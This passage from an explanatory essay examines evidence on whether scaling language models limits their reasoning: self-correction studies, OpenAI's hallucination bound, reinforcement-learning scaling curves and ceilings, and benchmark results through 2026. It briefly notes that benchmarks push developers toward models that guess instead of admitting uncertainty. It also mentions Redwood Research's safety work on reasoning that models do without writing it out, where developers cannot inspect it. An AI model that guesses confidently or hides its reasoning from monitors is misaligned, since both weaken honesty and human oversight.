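*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), another DeepMind paper, tested whether language models can find their own mistakes. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, with no hint about whether it had been right. The questions came from GSM8K, the set of primary-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

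| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after two reviews | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, but when it did change an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, so asking a model to look for problems may push it towards a different option.

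Some of the drops in score are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 was tested on every question, but the other models were tested on a random 200 from each test, so GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by only three maths problems and two common-sense questions. Llama 2's fell by 51 maths problems, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The wording of the prompt also mattered. After one review, Llama 2 scored 43.5% in maths with one prompt and 58% with another.

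Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop reviewing. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce most of this gain. Each question has five options, so a program that started with GPT-3.5's answers, replaced the wrong ones with guesses among the untried options, and stopped when it was right would reach about 88% after two rounds.

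Extra computation helped when the researchers used it differently. In a separate test on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer per problem and 88.2% when it wrote nine and the researchers took the most common one. When three copies of the model criticised each other's work, also producing nine answers per problem in total, they scored only 83.0%.

The paper didn't measure scaling. Its four models came from two companies and differed in training as well as size. GPT-4 lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5 in maths and far less on common sense, so even an informal comparison shows no clear trend. The "yet" in the title also matters, because the researchers expected others to look for methods that work.

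### Training a model to correct itself

Within a year, a DeepMind team had such a method. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to attempt a problem twice, again with no feedback between attempts at test time.

The researchers first trained a model on examples of successful corrections, but this barely helped. The model either learned to fix the kinds of mistakes in the examples, which were no longer the mistakes it made, or learned to leave its answer unchanged.

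Reinforcement learning worked better because the model trained on its own current mistakes. In the first stage, the team rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. This prevented training from improving only the first answer. In the second stage, the team rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

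The team used Gemini 1.5 Flash for maths and Gemini 1.0 Pro for coding. The figures below are percentages of the full set of problems.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, after training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Coding, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
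| Coding, after training | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, nearly all the improvement in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Such changes were the weakness Huang and colleagues had identified. In coding, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

The maths gain was a modest 4.4 percentage points between attempts, or 22 problems out of 500, and the team trained the models for only one round of correction. Reinforcement learning also didn't automatically teach self-correction. When the team rewarded only single attempts, the accuracy of the model's first answers rose to 61.8%, but it fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed them.

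Even so, these results make it hard to use the 2023 failure as proof of a permanent limit. Kumar and colleagues kept the same pretrained model and changed only its later training. The failure may still support the pretraining claim, but not the system claim, which covers every kind of further training.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging but less direct. In Sinha and colleagues' long addition tasks, earlier mistakes did not disrupt models trained through reinforcement learning to reason in writing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment in which four leading models answered factual questions twice and chose the better answer, which raised their accuracy by one or two percentage points. The gain doesn't show that models can now correct their reasoning reliably, because choosing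 between two answers may be easier than finding a mistake in one, and recalling facts is not the same as reasoning.

### What OpenAI proved about hallucinations

The *Nature* article grew out of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that people cite most readily as proof of a limit. The preprint explains why models produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. One passage is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. Skila AI (2026) nevertheless reported that OpenAI had proved hallucinations to be "a mathematically unavoidable feature" of language models.

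The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are false ones picked at random. We can make any language model take this test by counting a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1/F, where F is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

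error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/F − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a false statement appears in the model's output and in the test. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability of more than 1/F but makes up only 1/(2F) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects true statements, it is giving them too little probability, and a calibrated model must be giving the difference to false ones.

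Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal chance. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is 50%. Since its calibration gap is zero, the formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would actually be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

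### Why abstaining escapes the bound

Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", while the training text always gives the date. All of the model's output is above the cut-off and none of the training text is, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the formula falls below zero, so the formula allows the model an error rate of zero.

Pretraining tends to discourage this behaviour because, if δ isn't zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by some factor would lower the loss. Later training can have a different goal. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

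Kalai and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the public, lists that claim as a misconception. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. The headlines seem to have confused this limit on accuracy with the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

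Abstaining also has a drawback, which the *Nature* experiment measured on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model wrote two answers to each question and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. The rates of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty for mistakes.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
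|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. According to the preprint, nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have a reason to train models that guess. The proposed remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and apply that penalty in scoring.

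Other theoretical work cited in the preprint suggests that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucinations by limiting its output, but this doesn't add to its knowledge.

### What the bound has to do with reasoning

The bound applies most clearly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which have no pattern that would let a model work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items in a sample seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

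A maths problem is different, because the question determines the answer. Kalai and colleagues use the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. They attribute V3's mistake to the model being poorly suited to the task, a problem that better training can fix. Their theory also covers problems too hard for any practical computer, such as breaking strong encryption, but people can't solve those either.

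An earlier version of the theory is even less suitable as a test of reasoning. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework counts a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the documents that the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something Wikipedia doesn't contain. By that definition, a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination.

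The 2025 bound has no term for parameter count or compute, so scale can affect it only through the other terms. The preprint reports no experiment that varies parameter count or compute. According to OpenAI's summary, spelling mistakes disappear with scale because spelling follows consistent patterns, while rare, arbitrary facts remain a problem. The theory takes a model's ability to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning as an input, so researchers have to measure whether larger models are better at it.

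## Check whether the laws cover models trained to reason

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 predict a model's loss at the end of pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained further on reasoning and which wrote out long working before each answer. OpenAI credited these two changes for o1's much better results in maths and coding. The older laws can't predict how much either change will improve a model. Researchers have since fitted new laws to this kind of training, and some of them do have ceilings on performance.

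### How o1 learned to reason

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that o1 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Earlier models could do this too, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it through large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one isn't working.

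OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, but other teams have described similar methods. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 16 attempts at each maths problem. A program then checked only the final answer of each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

The training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for that problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is then −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

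This training took little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for the RL stage of its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

### Why the gains don't appear in L(N, D)

DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.937 nats for Chinchilla using only the numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). RL would change the values of Chinchilla's parameters but not their number, and it would add no pretraining text. The formula would therefore still give 1.937, however much better the model became at maths and whether it wrote 100 tokens before answering or 10,000.

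Counting the RL attempts as extra training tokens wouldn't fix this, because RL has a different goal. Suppose 30% of the web pages that contain a certain sum get it wrong. A model would get the lowest possible average loss on the answer, 0.61 nats, by giving the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. RL rewards only the right answer. A model that learned to give the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39 nats on those web pages, but would be much better at the sum.

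The floor in DeepMind's formula limits how well a model can match existing text, but reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for matching text. So a model can get better at reasoning while its loss on ordinary text gets worse.

The older laws also leave out the compute needed to run the model after training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that they give the best design for a model "trained once and queried once". A developer who expects to generate many answers to each question has to include the compute for all of them, which favours a smaller model trained on more text than DeepMind recommended.

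Pretraining loss still matters indirectly. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, showed them examples of written reasoning, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. If the same is true for language, better pretraining makes RL more productive, but the 2020 and 2022 laws don't show by how much.

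### What more compute buys

OpenAI's announcement includes two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out from the spacing on the axes that each covers about a hundredfold increase.

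| Type of compute | Rise in accuracy from 100 times the compute | Ord's estimate of the increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 20% to 80% | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% to 66% | 10,000 times |

The figure of 10,000 is a round number, and extending the RL line at the same slope gives a factor of about 4,000. OpenAI's graph for its next reasoning model, o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which implies a factor of about 7,000. By any of these estimates, RL compute must grow far more than inference compute for the same improvement. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the RL compute improves results about as much as three times the inference compute.

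Scaling up RL still looked worthwhile because it started from so little compute. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached the point where RL took as much compute as pretraining.

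Ord also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. This estimate is much less certain because it assumes that 100 times the pretraining compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute, then converts that into RL compute with the rule of thumb above. An error in either step would change the estimate by a large factor, as would a better training method.

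Performance rises more steeply with inference compute, but every question adds to the total compute used. A model of Chinchilla's size needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations to write 10,000 tokens, which is about one part in 420 million of the compute that trained Chinchilla. Long answers therefore add little compute relative to training until a company has to provide hundreds of millions of them.

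Extra attempts can greatly improve performance without changing the model. OpenAI gave the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to a version of o1 with extra training in programming. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, and 362 with 10,000, which was above the gold medal threshold. This works only where there is a way to check which submission is right, such as the olympiad's tests.

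Ord concludes that more compute may now do much less to make models more intelligent, as opposed to giving them longer to think. This is a version of the cost claim, and a serious one for RL. But o1's accuracy was still rising at the right-hand edge of both graphs, so the graphs give no evidence of a level that more compute can't pass.

### A law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues did find such a level, at least for a particular model and training method. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and tested the models on 1,000 maths problems held out from training. The share of attempts that were right followed an S-shaped curve:

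R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Each fit applies to one model and one set of training problems.

| RL run | Fitted ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 |
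| Same model, longer written reasoning | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Same model, larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Repeated runs suggest an error of about 2 percentage points in each ceiling. To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run with larger batches, and it accurately predicted the next 50,000.

These curves flatten much sooner than the pretraining curves. With standard settings, a run that uses ten times C_mid gets 99% of the possible gain. The formula implies that the model was less than 1.5 points below its ceiling by the end of the 100,000-hour run, so another 100,000 hours would have improved it very little.

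This ceiling is better evidence of a limit than DeepMind's floor, because the curve visibly levelled off, whereas every run used to fit DeepMind's floor of 1.69 was still far above it. As in OpenAI's 2020 maths experiment, entropy can't explain the ceiling. A sceptic can fairly say that this 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving while still getting over a third of its attempts wrong.

But the ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained, so it isn't a limit on language models in general. Longer reasoning and larger batches each raised it by 3.5 points, and a larger model raised it by 10. With an earlier version of the method, just using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some changes that gave better results early on led to lower ceilings. The experiments cover only two models and mostly maths, which is too little to show how the ceiling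 changes as models grow.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the shape of the curve fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run and got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, they got 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, close to where the run levelled off. The run was long enough for the team to check these estimates, but nobody has been able to check an estimate of DeepMind's floor this way.

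Other runs haven't levelled off so clearly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling. Both fitted equally well at first. When the team extended training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. Meta reports straight-line gains for its 2026 model Muse Spark, but these were on the problems used in training, and a model can improve on those without getting better at new ones.

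### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A ceiling would matter more if RL could only bring out what a model had already learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is mostly what happens. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

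An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before RL) solves one on 10% of attempts and the other on 1%. After RL, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, base model | Problems solved, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
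| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in maths, coding and problems with images. RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version within 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

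Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check, the team read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the primary-school maths test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The same pattern appeared in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

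The team's evidence that RL produced no new lines of reasoning is weaker. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, but the team tested this on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

### The replies

One reply is that the RL was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solutions beyond the base model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more RL would let a model surpass its base model.

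Results from 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate experiment, much of the early gain came from learning to format answers correctly. Training then seemed to level off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when formatting was ignored.

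*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised the total above the base model's, while training on easier ones could lower it.

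Cheng and colleagues found that RL can improve or worsen a model's results. In maths, it usually improved results with one attempt and worsened them with 1,024. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL on maths problems raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a coding test, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed RL's effect.

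They also had each model answer 240 questions 16 times and compared the strategies in the solutions. The base model used an average of 3.2 different strategies per question, and the RL-trained model used 2.7. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model hadn't used for that question. In one coding problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

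This still doesn't prove that RL created the strategy, since the base model might have used it on a seventeenth attempt. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making rare strategies more common. A test with a limited number of attempts therefore can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one that RL made more common.

The difference matters even less for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step gives it an 82% chance of completing the proof on the first attempt. The model can now prove something that was out of reach in practice, even though it has learned no new type of step.

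Even if RL can't take a small model past the limits of its base model, training on a stronger model's solutions can. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

The findings are also hard to combine with the argument that predicting text can't teach reasoning. If RL only brings out existing ability, the ability behind the valid solutions that Yue and colleagues read came from pretraining. A sceptic could still consistently argue that pretraining produces some reasoning but less than a person's, and that RL can't add the rest. But that argument needs a measurement of how much reasoning pretraining can produce, and pass@k on a few small models doesn't measure this.

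### Is the result still a language model?

A model trained to reason with RL is still a language model by the definition used for the scaling laws, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by drawing from those probabilities, just as it did before RL.

However, RL changes what the model's probabilities mean. After pretraining, they estimate how a text will continue. RL moves them towards whatever earns a reward. For example, a model rewarded only for writing "heads" would learn to give "heads" a probability of 1, which would maximize its reward but wouldn't describe a fair coin. In this narrower sense, a model that has undergone heavy RL is no longer a statistical model of language.

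How far a real model moves from being a statistical model of text depends on its training. Some developers penalize a model for straying from its pretrained probabilities, but Khatri and colleagues did not. If RL-trained models mostly write solutions that were already likely under their base models, as Yue and colleagues argue, the trained models remain fairly close to statistical models of text. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, points out that o1 still rests on a fixed set of pretraining data. A system that runs programs or checks its answers with outside tools has moved further, since some of its reasoning happens outside the network.

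Either use of "language model" is reasonable, as long as it stays the same throughout an argument. Someone might say that language models can't reason and then, shown a good proof from o1, reply that o1 isn't really a language model. Someone who replies this way can keep the pretraining claim, which was never about models with further training, but has to give up the system claim. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they cite o1 as proof that the 2020 scaling laws lead to human-level reasoning, since those laws didn't predict what RL would do.

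The two claims avoid the dispute over the word because they specify the training instead. Each finding then bears on them differently:

| Finding | Pretraining claim | System claim |
|---|---|---|
| RL makes a model reliable at problems it rarely solved before | Some support, since pretraining left the ability unreliable | Evidence against |
| The base model can solve the same problems in many attempts | Evidence against, since pretraining produced the ability | Little effect |
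| RL solves problems the base model failed 256 times | Some support | Evidence against |
| RL levels off for one model and method | Little effect | Weak support, until another change raises the ceiling |

The ceiling would strongly support the system claim only if it stayed below human level as developers enlarged the model, improved its pretraining, gave it more varied problems and let it reason for longer. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling rose with a larger model and with longer reasoning. They left the effects of pretraining compute and RL data to later research.

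## Set the tests and compare them with the record

People who don't say in advance what would change their minds about a limit to scaling can explain away any result, whether by dismissing a success as a trick or by blaming a failure on the model being too small. The table gives a test for each of the four claims.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor claim | A model reasons as well as people do while its loss is still above the floor. | The loss on one text stops falling at every size, and the models still make reasoning errors that people don't. | A loss above zero, or a lower loss on different text. |
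| Cost claim | The price of a given standard of reasoning falls until human-level work is affordable. | The price of further gains outgrows both budgets and savings from better methods, with systems still below human level. | A very expensive training run, or a steep curve with no target marked on it. |
| Pretraining claim | Larger pretraining, with everything else fixed, keeps improving reasoning on new problems up to human level. | In the same comparison, reasoning stops improving well below human level. | A better score from a model that also had more RL or more time to answer. |
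| System claim | A system reliably matches people on new problems of a kind the sceptic named beforehand. | The same failures persist through several generations of larger models, further training and better tools. | One success or one failure. |

A single system that reasons at human level would refute the system claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because systems may fail a test in 2026 and pass it in 2027. The sceptic also has to name the kind of reasoning before the test is run. Otherwise, the sceptic can answer each success with a new demand.

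### Making the comparisons fair

To test the pretraining claim, researchers need models that differ in pretraining but not in later training or time to answer. Companies rarely change only one thing at a time. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up around when reasoning models appeared. But in the same few months, developers had increased inference compute, used more RL and taught models to write out their reasoning, so researchers can't tell from the acceleration which change mattered most.

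Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, much of the progress elsewhere came from later training and extra attempts.

The problems also have to be new or private, to avoid data contamination. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by taking questions from research papers that weren't yet public. Unsolved problems are even safer, since nobody has an answer for the model to memorise.

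A fair count of the resources used to solve a problem includes the failed attempts and the work of finding the successful one. Reliability also needs to be measured separately, because a system that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts would be of little use unless it could also tell which attempt was right.

### OpenAI's published losses

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that bear directly on the pretraining claim. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of its own code that the company kept out of their training. The post calls this loss "log-perplexity".

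| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | What OpenAI says the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Make good use of written reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | Produce important new results in mathematics |

All three losses are far below DeepMind's floor of 1.69, but they don't disprove it, because they were measured on different text with different tokens. They do count against the claim that a loss floor limits reasoning. OpenAI's losses were still falling in 2026, so its models hadn't reached their floor on this text. If one of them could already solve research problems in mathematics, the floor wasn't limiting it there.

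Pretraining loss fell slowly until February 2026, then about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it. At the earlier rate, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for 0.08. This gives some support to Newport's 2025 view that pretraining had stalled after GPT-4. The faster fall since then shows that a stall of about three years wasn't a permanent limit.

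Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining is still improving. That seems right for loss, at least on code. But the pretraining claim is about larger pretraining, and the data don't separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to greater compute efficiency rather than the amount of compute.

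Under OpenAI's 2020 law, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through size alone takes about 37 times the compute. Starting from the outside estimates for GPT-4, this comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training run. So size could account for the whole fall without any change in the law. But this is a rough estimate, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to web text, which may behave differently from code, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used.

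The choice of text used to measure loss is another weakness. A company that adds more code to its training data may lower its loss on code faster than on other text. OpenAI accepts that loss on its own code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

The evidence linking loss to reasoning is weaker than the evidence on loss itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and says important results began to appear when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. It doesn't say whether later training and the time spent answering stayed the same. OpenAI also acknowledges that writing out reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing this loss.

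OpenAI predicts further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. The company also expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor, with each small improvement bringing a larger increase in intelligence. Gwern made a similar argument in 2020. This argument may be true, but someone who holds it can treat both a fast fall and a slow one as good news, so testing it requires measuring reasoning as well as loss.

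### Answering without written reasoning

A more direct test of pretraining is to make models answer immediately, without writing out their working. They then have to do all their reasoning inside the network as they produce the answer, so longer reasoning can't make up for weak pretraining.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes this approach with 43 benchmarks, extending earlier measurements by Ryan Greenblatt. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) The researchers estimate how long a typical person needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time. Their main concern is safety, because developers can't check a model's reasoning for dangerous plans if the model doesn't write it down. The same measurement, repeated on larger and larger models, would also help test the pretraining claim.

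*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) looks for unwritten reasoning differently, by checking whether reasoning models arrive at the answer to a maths problem before they have written out the working. It uses two sets of problems in 11 languages. Models sometimes do arrive early, and larger ones do so more often, at least in languages with plenty of training text. Memorised answers explain part of this. On the harder problems, early answers largely disappear at every model size.

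That last result and Sinha and colleagues' addition task, in which no model could handle more than six words at once without written reasoning, give the pretraining claim some support. But developers had already trained these models further, often to reason in writing, and that training may have done little to teach them to work without it. Evidence of this kind is scarce, and it shows more about what models can do without written reasoning than about how that ability grows with pretraining.

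A better experiment would give base models of several sizes the same brief training in how to answer questions, then test them on new problems that people had also been timed solving. The most important result would be how quickly the models improved with compute. Suppose the smallest model could solve problems that take people one minute, and every tenfold increase in compute doubled that time. Solving eight-hour problems would then take about nine doublings, or a billion times the compute, and the pretraining claim would look strong. If each tenfold increase instead made the time ten times longer, about 500 times the compute would be enough.

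### Hard mathematics and unfamiliar games

Systems that combine pretraining with RL, long answers and tools have improved much faster on two tests designed to be difficult. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, consists of research-level maths problems whose answers a program can check. ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal itself. People can solve all of them.

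| Test | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's context features | | 99.9% |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a perfect solver should still have scored above 50% on that tier.

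According to the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra later solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best systems. This is strong evidence against the system claim as it applies to hard problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence where part of the difficulty is deciding what to ask.

GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show why test conditions matter. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test and manages the information the model can see. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, and the 37-point difference came from the harness. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing it with earlier models, because the standard harness is the same for every company. The system claim allows developers to equip a model however they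 like, so the 99.9% score is relevant to that claim. Neither score helps much with the pretraining claim, because GPT-6 Astra differs from the models of March 2026 in more than pretraining.

In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, Mowshowitz also mentions in passing that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic reportedly used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, memorisation can't explain the result. But a mathematician took part, and a list of solved problems leaves out the ones the system tried and failed to solve.

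### How long a task a system can finish

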